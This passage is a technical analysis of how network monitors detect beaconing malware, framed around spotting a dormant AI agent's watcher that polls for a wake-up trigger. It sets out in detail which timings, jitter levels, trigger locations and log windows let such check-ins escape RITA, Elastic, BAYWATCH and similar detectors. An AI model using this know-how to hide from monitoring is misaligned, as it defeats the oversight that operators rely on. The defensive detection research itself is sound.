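The drawback is that almost half the data can have no effect on the MAD. Suppose a web page loads several items a few seconds apart and its reader then pauses for longer and longer. The gaps, in seconds, might be 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 30, 90, 240 and 700. Their MAD is only 1.5 seconds, which a slightly unsteady timer could also produce. Their Bowley skewness is 0.98, close to the maximum, and no simple timer produces that. A detector that uses both measures can rule out traffic that looks like a timer on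 only one of them.

### What jitter does to the numbers

Jitter spreads the gaps out deliberately, so it affects most of them, unlike a sleeping laptop. Suppose the mean gap is m and every gap within a fraction j of it, above or below, is equally likely. The possible gaps then cover a range 2jm wide. The standard deviation of an even spread is its width divided by √12, which here comes to jm/√3. Dividing by m leaves

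CV = j/√3.

With 20% jitter, j is 0.2 and the CV is about 0.12. For an hourly check-in, that means gaps anywhere from 48 to 72 minutes. Purely random contacts, which are equally likely at any moment however recent the last one was, make a useful comparison:

| Timing | CV | MAD divided by median | Bowley skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±20% jitter | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 |
| ±50% jitter | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0 |
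| ±100% jitter | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Purely random | 1 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

Jitter weakens the evidence without removing it. Even when the gap varies from zero to twice its mean, the CV stays well below that of random contacts, and the gaps remain symmetrical around the mean. But a detector that accepts only a CV below 0.1 would miss a beacon with only 20% jitter. In *Tuning statistical logic*, a chapter from a textbook on searching networks for intruders, Manning warns that the standard deviation alone is not enough against jitter and introduces quantiles, of which quartiles are one kind.

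Programs apply a jitter percentage in different ways. Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals also use, only subtracts jitter from the chosen delay, according to Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day*. A 30-second delay with 25% jitter therefore gives gaps of 22.5 to 30 seconds, with a mean of 26.25 and a CV of about 0.08. When Active Countermeasures tested that combination, the recorded gaps ran from 22 to 30 seconds and were most often 26, which matches the prediction after the tool's rounding down.

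With a 300-second delay, the chart of gaps between connections lost its clear shape. By calculation, about 330 gaps a day were spread over 76 possible values, or roughly four per value. Averaging every ten neighbouring values restored the overall shape.

Counting connections per hour can also reveal a beacon despite jitter. Active Countermeasures' *Detecting Beacons With Jitter* gives the example of a 60-second check-in that varies by 50% either way. The short and long gaps largely cancel out, so each hour still contains about 60 connections. The count would typically vary by only two or three, compared with about eight for random contacts with the same average. The method needs a long enough record, because a sample of one or two minutes can easily miss the beacon, according to the same article.

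How often malware uses jitter also matters. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (Oprea, Li and colleagues, 2014) examined 43 backdoor samples from the hacking group APT1. Only four had randomised timing, and the rest checked in periodically with small variations. This evidence is old and comes from one group, and most modern attack frameworks offer jitter as a setting. It does show that real spies have relied on plain timers, but we don't know whether a dormant agent's watcher would use a plain timer or add jitter.

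### How RITA scores a pair

RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics) is a free, open-source tool that uses these ideas to rank suspicious connections. According to the project's own page, Active Countermeasures' *RITA*, it reads logs from Zeek, a program that records each network connection. It can also analyze stored packets after Zeek has converted them. Active Countermeasures' *Intro to RITA v5* adds that the tool examines the previous 24 hours of traffic every hour, so a watcher that checks in hourly would contribute about 24 connections to each analysis.

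RITA normally first discards connections between two internal machines, unless an administrator has listed an address for inclusion. It would therefore miss a watcher that checks the company's own wiki or file server for its trigger, though it might still detect the watcher's name lookups, which it treats separately.

The remaining pairs also need a minimum number of connections. pkg.go.dev's *config* (2024), the code documentation for version 5.0.8, lists this as a setting called the unique connection threshold, which each organisation can change. The same documentation lists weights for four sub-scores:

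- **Timing** rates the regularity of the gaps. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, describes this part of RITA as a combination of Bowley skewness and MAD.
- **Data size** rates how similar the amounts of data are from one connection to the next.
- **Duration** depends on how much of the day the pair stayed in contact. Its settings include a minimum number of hours and an ideal number of consistent hours.
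- **Histogram** rates the pattern of connections over the hours of the day, including patterns with two common levels.

The histogram setting for two levels is useful because even a perfect timer can give different counts from hour to hour. Active Countermeasures' *AC-Hunter User Guide v6.3* (2023), the manual for RITA's commercial relative, shows a beacon with gaps of 2,048 or 2,049 seconds, about 34 minutes. Most hours contain two check-ins, but six contain only one. A test for a flat hourly count would give this beacon a lower score, although its gaps vary by only a second.

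With T, S, D and H for the four sub-scores and w for their weights, the beacon score is

score = wT·T + wS·S + wD·D + wH·H.

In a hypothetical example with four scores weighted at 0.25 each, a pair with heavy jitter might get 0.6 for timing and 1 for the other three, for a total of 0.90. Jitter alone may therefore not push a beacon far down the list. The pkg.go.dev documentation for an early version of RITA lists only a timing score and a size score, alongside statistics such as the skewness and dispersion of the gaps and sizes.

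Data size should be scored separately because an unanswered check-in repeats the same short exchange, as Strand explains in *Detecting Malware Beacons With Zeek and RITA*. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (Subramaniam, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured normal traffic and traffic from known botnets, which are groups of infected machines under one operator. The median botnet connection carried about 1,000 bytes in 5 packets, compared with 14,000 bytes in 19 packets for normal traffic. The number of packets hardly varied in the botnet traffic, with a standard deviation typically below 1.

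Transfer sizes can also show whether a dormant program has been activated. In an example from the AC-Hunter guide, an infected machine made about 20,000 transfers of roughly 50 bytes each, and Active Countermeasures concludes that the attacker never activated it. Orders and results would have added some larger transfers. A sudden change in size could similarly show when a dormant AI agent wakes. This works best if the agent's check-ins normally return a short "nothing has changed" reply. If the agent downloads a busy public page instead, the size could change whenever somebody edits the page.

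A training exercise with an older version of RITA shows that the robust measures can tolerate a long interruption. Active Countermeasures lists one pair with only 24 connections, and 15 of the 23 gaps between them were exactly 1,800 seconds, or half an hour. The longest and shortest gaps differed by more than 12 hours, yet the measured dispersion was 0 because more than half of the gaps were identical. The pair scored 0.833. The long interruption would have dominated a standard deviation, as it did for the sleeping laptop.

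#### From a score to a warning

AC-Hunter's guide treats a score above 98% as highly suspect and one below 80% as probably not a beacon, and recommends a closer look at anything in between. In another instalment of Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day*, simulated malware that changed its method of communication several times scored 96.5% over 1,750 connections in RITA version 5. An analyst who used the older guide and checked only scores above 98% would have missed it.

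Version 5 converts scores into four severity levels: low, medium, high and critical. It then adjusts them using other evidence, including a rare software signature, a mismatch between a file's declared and apparent type, how many internal machines contact the address, and how recently the first of them did so. Even a perfectly regular connection becomes critical only if these adjustments raise it above the high level.

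The age of a connection is a poor guide to whether it comes from a dormant agent. Active Countermeasures reasons that if internal machines have contacted an address for more than 90 days, there is probably a business need, whereas an address first seen a few hours ago deserves investigation. RITA can lower the score of an address that the network has contacted for a long time. That makes sense for a fresh infection, but a backup agent might wait for months before anything wakes it, and its check-ins would look more trustworthy with time. The number of machines contacting the address is still useful if the agent has its own server, but it makes the agent's traffic look normal if the trigger is on a site that half the company visits.

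### Elastic's alternative

Elastic, a company that sells software for searching and monitoring logs, uses a rule with a different design. As Elastic's *Network Beaconing Framework* describes, it divides time into equal buckets instead of relying on the individual gaps. The tests listed in Elastic's *Network Beaconing* then ask how the buckets compare:

- Does the amount of data sent and received have a low CV?
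- For frequent check-ins, do the counts per bucket vary little relative to their size?
- For infrequent check-ins, does the series match a shifted copy of itself? This is autocorrelation, one of the methods for finding repeating periods.

The framework can discard a fraction of the highest and lowest bucket values before it calculates the first two measures, so that a sleeping laptop doesn't distort the result. RITA uses medians to similar effect. Both approaches protect against a few odd values, but trimming requires someone to decide in advance how much to discard. Elastic warns that the tests become unreliable if trimming leaves too little data.

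Elastic's default window is six hours, though users can change it. An hourly watcher makes about six check-ins in that time, compared with 24 in RITA's window. Elastic's default is therefore better suited to check-ins minutes apart.

Elastic's *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity* checks the statistical model's results every five minutes. It fires when the model has marked traffic as beaconing and the program responsible is not on a list of exceptions, which includes Outlook, Microsoft Teams, Microsoft's antivirus software and several Linux update tools. A stricter rule, *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity with High Confidence*, fires only at a beaconing score of 3. Elastic gives both rules a low severity and a risk score of 21, so it treats even a high-confidence match as a reason to investigate rather than proof of an intrusion.

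The main advantage of Elastic's rule over RITA is that it can use program names. Its logs come from software on the computer itself, so it can separate a mail program from an unfamiliar one that contacts the same provider. But its exceptions can also hide malicious check-ins. The list of programs it ignores includes "Java", a name that covers every program that runs on Java. By default Elastic also leaves out known Microsoft addresses, which would hide check-ins to an Outlook mailbox of the kind that FINALDRAFT made. Organisations can adjust the filters, as Elastic's *Network Beaconing Identification* notes, but removing one brings back the harmless traffic it suppressed.

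Clustering is another way to handle outliers. Beacon Huntress, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, looks for groups of similar gaps. One method in the institute's *Algorithms Used Within Beacon Huntress* puts gaps in the same cluster if they lie within a set distance of each other. In the laptop example, it could group the nine gaps near 60 minutes and leave out the 180-minute gap. It also requires a minimum number of connections, because a few similar gaps can easily be a coincidence.

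### Where interval statistics break down

Connections made at random times can look regular by chance, especially when there are few of them. If a pair has three connections at purely random times, there is a 10% chance that the two gaps between them have a CV below 0.1. The chance falls to about 1.2% with three gaps and about 0.16% with four. Among 10,000 such pairs, a detector with that limit would flag about 1,000 if each pair had two gaps, 120 if each had three, and 16 if each had four, though none of them runs on a timer. *Network Security Modelling with Distributional Data* (2022) likewise cautions that a standard deviation is usable only if the sample is large enough.

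Requiring a minimum number of connections removes most of these accidents, but it also removes slow beacons. A watcher that checks every six hours makes about four connections in RITA's 24-hour window, however exact its timer.

Reused connections can cause the same problem for a fast program. Software often sends many requests through one open connection because opening a new one takes time. A flow record describes the whole connection, so a thousand requests may leave one line in the log and no gaps to measure. In Sohail's test, a program set to make about ten requests a second left fewer than 12 connection records in a minute, and he reports that RITA gave it a score of 0. AC-Hunter lists long connections separately for such cases. A watcher that held one connection open while waiting for its trigger would appear on that list and not among the beacons.

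Shared addresses break the assumption that a pair represents two computers. Many offices put all their machines behind one public address, and a sensor outside the office records only that address. Suppose two machines in such an office each contact the same server exactly once an hour, one of them ten minutes after the other. The combined gaps alternate between 10 and 50 minutes. Their CV is 0.67 and their MAD is 20 minutes, so both measures suggest irregular traffic even though each machine is perfectly regular. Robust statistics cannot help here because neither gap length is in the majority. The defender has to move the sensor inside the office or find another way to separate the machines.

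Inside the network, one machine may also have several addresses over time. Most addresses were temporary in the company that Oprea and colleagues studied, which had more than 100,000 machines. If a laptop receives a new address every morning, a week of its check-ins can look like traffic from several computers. Defenders can use logs of which machine had which address to combine those check-ins into a single series.

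Regular check-ins may also look irregular when a large hosting service answers for one site from several addresses, which divides a watcher's check-ins among several pairs of addresses. Active Countermeasures simulated this with a 30-second beacon that chose randomly between two servers. The gaps between connections to a single server were about 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, each roughly half as common as the one before. AC-Hunter can reunite these connections by grouping them by the site's name instead of its address. Grouping by name also helps when a company sends all its web traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that would otherwise appear as everyone's destination. However, AC-Hunter's proxy analysis doesn't use data sizes because it can't obtain them reliably.

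Subramaniam and colleagues combined all the traffic to each external address instead of analyzing individual pairs. This works for a botnet's controller, which may receive calls from hundreds of infected machines and little other traffic. In one example, they plotted a single address in contact with 612 devices. But a dormant agent might be on only one machine, and a public site that held its trigger would have many ordinary visitors, so the combined traffic would look ordinary.

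Two programs on one machine can also contact the same address, which is likely if a watcher reads a mailbox at the company's own provider. Suppose the user's mail program checks every ten minutes and the watcher checks once an hour. Each hour, the watcher's connection splits one ten-minute gap into two, say of four and six minutes, and leaves the other five unchanged. The median is 10 and the MAD is 0. Using medians helped with the sleeping laptop, but here it hides the watcher, whose connections change too few gaps to affect either number.

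RITA might still flag the pair, but because of the mail program's regular connections. An analyst who recognised the mail program could then mark the pair as safe. Active Countermeasures warns that this hides all traffic between the two addresses, including connections the analyst didn't examine. To find the watcher, the defender needs to know which program opened each connection. AC-Hunter can look this up through a companion tool called BeaKer, if the organisation has installed it.

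## Finding a repeating period in noisy traffic

A search for repeating periods can find a dormant agent that checks in hourly, even when a mail program contacts the same provider every ten minutes. The detector counts connections in successive time intervals and looks for a pattern that repeats at regular intervals, rather than measuring the gaps between connections. Most of the published tests on network traffic date from 2009 to 2020 and used malware and ordinary software.

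### From connections to a spectrum

The detector first divides time into equal bins and counts the connections in each. With one-minute bins, a week of hourly check-ins becomes a series of 10,080 numbers, in which 168 ones are each followed by 59 zeros. The detector can't find a cycle shorter than two bins.

The next step is the periodogram, which measures how strongly the series repeats at each frequency. If x_n is the count in bin n, x̄ the mean count and N the number of bins, the height at k cycles per week is

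P(k) = (1/N) × { [Σ (x_n − x̄) cos(2πkn/N)]² + [Σ (x_n − x̄) sin(2πkn/N)]² },

where both sums run over all the bins.

A clock hand that makes k turns a week can illustrate the formula. Each check-in adds an arrow one unit long, pointing in the hand's direction at that moment, and the arrows join end to end in a chain. P(k) is the squared distance from the start of the chain to its end, divided by N. At 168 turns a week, the hand goes round once an hour, so all 168 arrows point the same way and P(168) is 168² / 10,080, or 2.8. At 169 turns, the arrows are spread evenly around the circle, so the chain ends where it started and P(169) is 0.

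When check-ins are an hour apart, a clock hand that turns twice an hour also points the same way at every check-in. The periodogram therefore has peaks at 30 minutes, 20 minutes, 15 minutes and so on down to 2 minutes, all as tall as the one at 60 minutes. These extra peaks are called harmonics, and they fall at multiples of the true frequency. Including the 60-minute peak, 30 of the 5,040 frequencies have peaks, each 168 times the average height.

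The method can separate the watcher from the mail program because the mail program's ten-minute rhythm has peaks at 10 minutes and its fractions, but none at 60, 30 or 20 minutes. The watcher's 60-minute peak therefore stays at 2.8. The mail program's connections raise the average, but the peak is still about 25 times the average. A detector that reported only the tallest peak would find the mail program and miss the watcher.

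### Ruling out chance

Random traffic also has peaks in its frequency spectrum. Among 5,040 frequencies, the tallest peak is typically about nine times the average height, so a detector needs a threshold higher than that.

AsSadhan and Moura (2013), in *An efficient method to detect periodic behavior in botnet traffic*, calculate one with Walker's large-sample test. The test statistic is twice the highest peak divided by the average height. In pure noise, the chance that a given frequency exceeds a value z on this scale is e^(−z/2), so the chance that none of m frequencies does is (1 − e^(−z/2))^m. If the defender accepts a false-alarm probability α, the threshold is

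z = −2 ln(1 − (1 − α)^(1/m)).

For the example week, with m = 5,040 and α = 1%, z is about 26, which corresponds to a peak 13 times the average. The hourly check-in scores 336.

The test is weaker when check-ins are rare. A watcher that checks in every six hours does so 28 times a week, so its peak can be only about 28 times the average. In *Periodic Behavior in Botnet Command and Control Channels Traffic*, AsSadhan, Moura and Lapsley (2009) likewise found that the test weakens as the period gets longer or the active part of each period gets shorter.

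Bashaiwth, AsSadhan and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Detection of Real-World Botnets' Command and Control Channels Traffic*, tested the method on real traffic from King Saud University in Saudi Arabia. They recorded more than 11 terabytes over 50 days, starting in December 2012, from a network with over 10,000 active machines. They examined traffic on a port used by IRC, an old chat system through which early botnets received orders. Using one-minute bins over 24 hours, they found a peak at a period of 49 minutes. The test statistic was 25 for the number of packets, just above their threshold of 23, and 44 for the number of distinct addresses. For the single machine behind most of the traffic, both figures rose to 45, because other people's chat connections no longer diluted the signal. On another day, the same machine showed a 42-minute period on a different port, with test statistics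 of 54 and 60.

The researchers concluded from these periods that the machine was a bot. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because it can only reject the hypothesis that the traffic was random. A harmless program that reconnected every 49 minutes would have produced the same result.

#### Shuffled copies

A detector can also set its threshold by shuffling the data. *BAYWATCH* (Hu, Jang and colleagues, 2016) presents a system for large company networks, and an IBM patent from the same group, *Detection of Beaconing Behavior in Network Traffic* (2017), describes its period search. For each source-destination pair, the program shuffles the counts and recomputes the periodogram, which keeps the number of connections the same but removes any rhythm. It repeats this many times and uses the tallest peak from the shuffled copies as the threshold. Only frequencies that exceed the threshold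 in the original series remain as candidates. For the hourly check-in, a shuffled week would typically have a tallest peak of about 0.15, far below 2.8.

Shuffling doesn't need Walker's assumption of a large sample, which is an advantage for pairs with few connections. However, reducing false alarms requires more shuffled copies, which takes more computing time. If a series has no pattern, its tallest peak is as likely as any copy's to be the highest overall. Ten copies therefore give a false alarm in one of every 11 such series, and a hundred copies in one of every 101. At a company with 700,000 pairs, even the lower rate would leave about 7,000 false candidates.

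A more serious problem is that Walker's test and shuffling both compare the traffic with a series that has no structure, and human traffic has structure even without a timer. People work in the daytime, so their connections have a strong peak at one cycle per day, and a single web page can open a burst of connections within seconds. Ordinary office browsing can therefore exceed both thresholds.

### Confirming the period

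Autocorrelation, the comparison of a series with a shifted copy of itself, provides a second check. For a shift of τ bins it is

r(τ) = (1/N) Σ x_n · x_(n+τ).

The hourly series lines up with itself at 167 of its 168 check-ins when shifted by 60 minutes and at none when shifted by 30, so the 30-minute peak in the periodogram must be a harmonic. The autocorrelation also has misleading peaks, but only at longer multiples of the true period, such as 120 and 180 minutes. The periodogram's false periods are all shorter than the true one, so 60 minutes is the only period that appears in both.

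Hu and colleagues first merge neighbouring candidate frequencies and discard impossible ones, then keep those whose autocorrelation is high enough. They also calculate a dominance score, the share of gaps that are close to the detected period. In their example, the gaps are 2, 5, 3, 5, 10, 5, 5 and 3 seconds, and four of the eight match a period of 5 seconds, so the score is 0.5. The autocorrelation and dominance scores can have equal weight in a combined periodicity score. The system then adjusts this score using other evidence, such as how many machines contact the destination.

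To search weeks or months of traffic, the system merges one-second bins into bins of 10 or 60 seconds and records only whether each contained a connection. The larger bins shorten the series, and ignoring the number of connections prevents a burst of downloads from outweighing a single check-in.

Hu and colleagues ran BAYWATCH on more than 30 billion records from a company's web proxy, covering five months and over 130,000 devices, and reported that it reliably detected malicious beaconing. A period can also help identify the malware. *Autocorrelation Analysis of Financial Botnet Traffic* (2018) used autocorrelation to distinguish between several financial botnets.

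### Missed check-ins and jitter

The period can still be found when many check-ins are missing. If the watcher's computer is off for half of them, at random times, the remaining 84 arrows still point the same way. The peak falls to a quarter of its height, but the average height also halves, so the peak is still 84 times the average. By the same arithmetic, the peak from only 14 check-ins in a week could exceed the 1% threshold if the pair had no other traffic, though Walker's formula isn't reliable for so few.

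A restart can move the peak. If the computer restarts in the middle of the week and the check-ins shift from the hour to half past, the arrows from the two halves of the week point in opposite directions and cancel. The peak at exactly 60 minutes disappears, and two peaks replace it at 59.6 and 60.4 minutes, each about 40% as high. A detector would still report a period of about an hour.

Jitter does more damage because its errors usually accumulate. In the attack tools that Fox-IT's *Hunting for beacons* (2020) describes, jitter changes each sleep time, so a late check-in also delays the start of the next sleep. With ±20% jitter on an hourly timer, each gap is typically off by about 7 minutes. After 75 check-ins, or roughly three days, the accumulated error is typically a full hour, so the directions of the arrows from the start of the week can't be used to predict those at the end.

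The table gives the expected height of two peaks over the example week, as a multiple of the average. The figures are calculated for a timer that picks each gap uniformly at random from the range shown.

| Jitter on each gap | Peak at 60 minutes | Peak at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 168 | 168 |
| ±5% | 80 | 27 |
| ±10% | 27 | 7 |
| ±20% | 7 | 1.6 |
| ±50% | 1 | 1 |

The harmonics fade first. At ±20% the expected height of the main peak is also below the threshold of 13, but the peak has spread across many neighbouring frequencies, and the actual height at each one varies widely around the expected value. One of them may exceed the threshold by chance, so a detector would find such a watcher in some weeks and miss it in others. At ±50% almost no peak remains, although the gaps are still much more regular than random ones.

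The height of the peak depends on whether the timing errors accumulate. A scheduled task that runs at a random moment within 12 minutes of each full hour varies just as widely around its target, but its errors don't carry over from one hour to the next, so its peak would still be about 97 times the average.

Jitter also weakens autocorrelation. With ±20% jitter, the gaps spread over about 24 one-minute bins, so no single shift lines up more than about 7 pairs. A perfect timer would line up 167, and random contacts about 3. Wider bins would group more of the jittered pairs under one shift but would also hide shorter periods.

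There is little good experimental evidence on how much jitter BAYWATCH tolerates. In a draft master's thesis, Nikkhah Nasab rebuilt the system in Python and extended it. The tests used one day of company web traffic from August 2023 and 13 artificial beacons with intervals of 10 to 300 seconds and jitter of 0.67% to 50%. Nikkhah Nasab concludes that detection works best with jitter below about 10%. However, the "amplitude scores" in an early draft equal 100% minus the jitter percentage in every row, so they cannot be measurements, and a later draft omits them.

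The later draft counts candidate points instead. Each 300-second beacon produced one, while a 10-second beacon with 20% jitter produced 153 and another with 50% jitter produced 429. Nikkhah Nasab interprets a high count as a sign of strong periodicity, but the 10-second beacon with more jitter had the higher count. The count probably reflects noise and the number of connections more than regularity.

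### Wavelets for infrequent traffic

A periodogram of a whole week of traffic shows a repeating period but not when it began. Splitting the week into shorter windows would help locate the start, but each window length favours some periods over others. Bartlett, Heidemann and Papadopoulos, in *Low-Rate, Flow-Level Periodicity Detection* (2011), used wavelets to search for periods from a few seconds to several hours without choosing a window length in advance.

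The method uses the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind. The program groups the counts into neighbouring pairs and makes two new series, each half as long as the original. One contains the average of each pair and the other contains half the difference. The program then does the same to both new series, and again to the four that result. Each round divides the frequencies into narrower bands and makes the timing coarser.

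The series 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 has a connection in every fourth bin. After two rounds, it becomes four series, each containing two identical numbers. Every difference in the third round is therefore zero, so four of the eight bands are empty and all the energy, or sum of squares, is in the other four. Random counts would spread the energy across all eight.

Bartlett and colleagues group at least 12 hours of connections into one-second bins. Their program reports a period when a narrow frequency band holds an unusually large share of the energy. To find when the rhythm started or stopped, it goes back a few rounds to a series with finer timing. The program uses only addition, subtraction and halving, and it skips branches that can't contain anything useful, which eliminates 70% of the branches after three rounds.

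In the main experiment, the researchers installed a keylogger, a program that records keystrokes, on a Windows computer in light everyday use. It emailed a report every three hours, and its connections made up about a tenth of the total. From three days of traffic, the detector estimated that a new periodic pattern began between noon and 9 p.m. on the second day, a range that includes the actual installation time of 4 p.m. The detector reported a period of six hours instead of three because, within a set of related frequencies, it chooses the lowest one that passes the threshold.

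Their longer report, *Using Low-Rate Flow Periodicities for Anomaly Detection* (2009), describes a test closer to the hourly watcher. A Linux computer checked for system updates once an hour until the researchers turned the checks off at 2 p.m. on the second day. The detector found the hourly period and again placed the change between noon and 9 p.m. With a dormant agent, the start of periodic traffic could show when the watcher was installed, and its end could mean that the agent had become active or that somebody had removed it.

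Background traffic is the main limit on detection. Bartlett and colleagues usually analyse all of a machine's connections together, and they found that periodic ones had to make up at least 5–10% of the total to be detected. An hourly watcher makes 24 connections a day, so it would reach that share only if the machine made no more than 240 to 480 connections a day, which an office worker can exceed in a morning of browsing. The researchers suggest removing irrelevant traffic first and analysing 24 or 48 hours at a time, because automatic connections continue overnight after people have gone home. *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* (2023) combines traffic from several networks, which can also strengthen a weak periodic signal.

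Bartlett and colleagues also found that jitter above 15% was fairly effective at hiding a rhythm in records of up to sixty periods, or two and a half days for an hourly timer. Similarly, with ±15% jitter and sixty gaps, the periodogram's expected peak is about 12 times the average, right at the 1% threshold for a record of that length. Bartlett and colleagues recommend watching for longer, but if the timing errors accumulate, a longer record eventually stops raising the peak. It then adds points to the hump, which helps only if the detector combines them, as a wavelet band does.

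### MORTON and its two rivals

The methods so far test each series against a threshold. *MORTON* (Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a small neural network trained to recognise the periodograms of infected machines. It works on company DNS logs and examines all of a device's lookups together instead of one source-destination pair at a time.

MORTON first removes lookups of well-known names and of names that many devices in the company request. It counts the remaining lookups in each hour of a week, which gives 168 numbers, and turns these into a periodogram of 83 values. A neural network takes those values and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

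For a controlled test, Daihes and colleagues took a week of DNS logs from 16,000 devices at eight companies. They assumed all the devices were clean and added simulated malware lookups to a random 5% of them. The simulated malware became active every 2 to 12 hours and made 5 to 15 lookups each time, either of one name or of several names in turn. They trained MORTON on 10,000 devices and used the other 6,000 to compare it with WARP and with BAYWATCH, which they ran with 10 and with 100 shuffled copies. WARP rounds the gaps between lookups, turns them into a string of symbols and searches the string for repetition.

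In the table, AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector ranks a random infected case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The running times are for 2,048 devices with about 700,000 pairs.

| Measure | MORTON | BAYWATCH, 10 copies | BAYWATCH, 100 copies | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, one name | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| AUC, several names | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
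| Share found at 1% false alarms | 77% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running time | 70 seconds | 16 minutes | almost 3 hours | almost 24 hours |

WARP was best at ranking simple beacons, but neither it nor BAYWATCH could be set strictly enough to reach a false-alarm rate of 1%. WARP's lowest rate was 3% and BAYWATCH's was 14.4%. With 100 copies, patternless traffic should set off BAYWATCH about 1% of the time, so most of its excess false alarms probably came from ordinary traffic that repeats regularly. The comparison is a little unfair to BAYWATCH, which was designed to use further filters to deal with such traffic.

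Daihes and colleagues also deleted between 0 and 90% of the malware's lookups. At a false-alarm rate of 14.4%, MORTON and BAYWATCH each found about 70% of the simple beacons on average across those levels, and WARP found about 40%. WARP probably did worse because it looked for equal gaps, and every missing lookup produces a longer gap.

The researchers then ran all three on a week of real DNS traffic from two companies with 20,000 users, and checked the results against VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security companies. MORTON flagged 77 devices, and VirusTotal linked 62% of them to known malicious names. BAYWATCH flagged 365 pairs with 19% confirmed, and WARP flagged 42 pairs with a similar share confirmed. These percentages are shares of the alarms, not of the infections, although the paper calls them true positive rates. BAYWATCH had about 69 confirmed alarms and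 MORTON about 48, but several of BAYWATCH's pairs may belong to the same device. MORTON's clear advantage over BAYWATCH was that it gave analysts far fewer alarms to check. One of BAYWATCH's false alarms was a legitimate trading tool that made lookups every two minutes.

A dormant agent's watcher would be harder to detect than the malware in these tests. It might make one lookup per check-in instead of 5 to 15, and none while the computer has the last answer cached. If it checked once an hour, it would add one lookup to every hourly count, which wouldn't create a cycle in the counts. Because MORTON counts lookups by the hour, it can't resolve cycles shorter than two hours. It did find a fake ad blocker that made lookups every 15 minutes, which the other two missed, but it must have detected some other pattern, perhaps the hours when the computer was on. If the watcher used a popular site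 for its trigger, MORTON would delete the lookups before searching for cycles.

### A newer test with faster botnets

The Lomb-Scargle periodogram, which astronomers developed for observations made at irregular times, fits waves to events at their actual times, so the events don't need to be grouped into fixed bins. Oškera, Koumar and colleagues, in *Botnet Detection Through Periodic Patterns in Command-and-Control Network Traffic* (2025), used it to select periodic traffic and then trained a machine-learning model to separate botnets from harmless programs.

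Oškera and colleagues tested the method on CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic more than ten years old, and on a new collection of their own. For the new one, they ran 32 botnet programs in isolated virtual machines for about 1,380 hours in total and recorded harmless traffic from a Czech internet provider's network. Nearly every alarm was correct on both collections. The method found over 90% of the botnet traffic in the new data with most settings, but often less than 60% in CTU-13, because many of those recordings were too short to establish a period. The high precision may be partly due to the set-up, since the botnet and harmless traffic came from different places. They warn that this could bias a model that uses packet timing directly.

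The botnets in the new collection were also far more active than a dormant agent needs to be, averaging one connection about every 31 seconds. The researchers searched for periods in windows of 5 to 60 minutes. A dormant agent that checks in hourly would make one or two connections in the longest window, and the method labels any series with too few connections as harmless before it reaches the model.

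## Catching check-ins that are hours or days apart

A dormant agent can check in rarely, since a backup that has already waited for months may lose little by waking half a day late. The longer the interval between check-ins, the fewer log lines its watcher leaves, but methods that score one source-destination pair at a time need many of them.

The table gives the number of check-ins from a watcher that runs exactly on schedule on a computer that is always on. The wake delay can be anything from zero to a full interval. If the trigger is equally likely to appear at any moment, the average delay is half the interval.

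| Polling interval | Check-ins in 24 hours | In 30 days | In 6 months | Average wake delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 43,200 | about 263,000 | 30 seconds |
| 1 hour | 24 | 720 | about 4,400 | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 | 30 | about 182 | 12 hours |
| 1 week | 0 or 1 | about 4 | 26 | 3.5 days |

Data volume doesn't help detect these check-ins either. At 5.7 kB each, the size in the earlier flow records, a year of weekly check-ins totals about 300 kB, which is less than many web pages.

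### How far back a detector can look

RITA examines 24 hours at a time, so a daily watcher produces one connection and no gaps to measure. Elastic's default six-hour window would contain a daily check-in only one time in four. In both cases the watcher gets no score, rather than a low one.

Thirty days of logs are enough to detect an agent that checks in daily but barely enough for one that checks in weekly, since it connects only about four times. If a company had 700,000 source-destination pairs with four randomly timed connections each, the gaps between connections would have a coefficient of variation (CV) below 0.1 by chance in about 8,400 pairs. After nine weekly check-ins, or two months, the chance that a random pair would have a CV that low is below one in a million.

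The periodogram takes longer. By Walker's formula, limiting false alarms to about one in 700,000 pairs requires a peak roughly 20 times the average, or about 20 punctual check-ins with no other traffic. An agent that checks in daily reaches that in about three weeks, and a weekly one in about five months. With ±20% jitter that accumulates, neither is likely to reach it, because the peak stops growing too early. The CV works better in this case, since each extra gap makes a low value less likely to arise by chance.

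Hu and colleagues argued for long-term analysis at several time scales. They ran BAYWATCH on five months of proxy records, which would contain about 150 check-ins from an agent that checks in daily, or 21 from one that checks in weekly. To repeat that analysis, most organisations would need to have decided in advance to keep their logs.

OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued on 22 May 2026, is the current US government rule. It requires federal agencies to keep logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. Detection software can run on searchable logs immediately, while retrievable logs may first have to come back from an archive. An agent that checks in weekly does so 52 times a year, but an automatic detector would normally see only the 26 check-ins in the searchable half.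 The rule doesn't cover national security systems.

The previous rule, from 2021, required agencies to keep logs for much longer. Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* gives the period as 30 months (12 of them in active storage), long enough to cover 130 weekly check-ins. OMB dropped the rule because keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The change may therefore shorten actual log retention by less than the difference between the two rules.

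Agencies also have 320 days from the release of a technical guide to reach the third of four levels on a maturity scale. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published the guide in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. The third level requires only three months of searchable logs, although the same memorandum lists six months as a minimum elsewhere. The third level also requires an inventory of at least 90% of a system's equipment and software, and logs for at least 90% of the inventoried items, so an agency could meet both conditions with logs for 81% of the total. Sensors elsewhere on the network might still record a watcher on one of the remaining machines.

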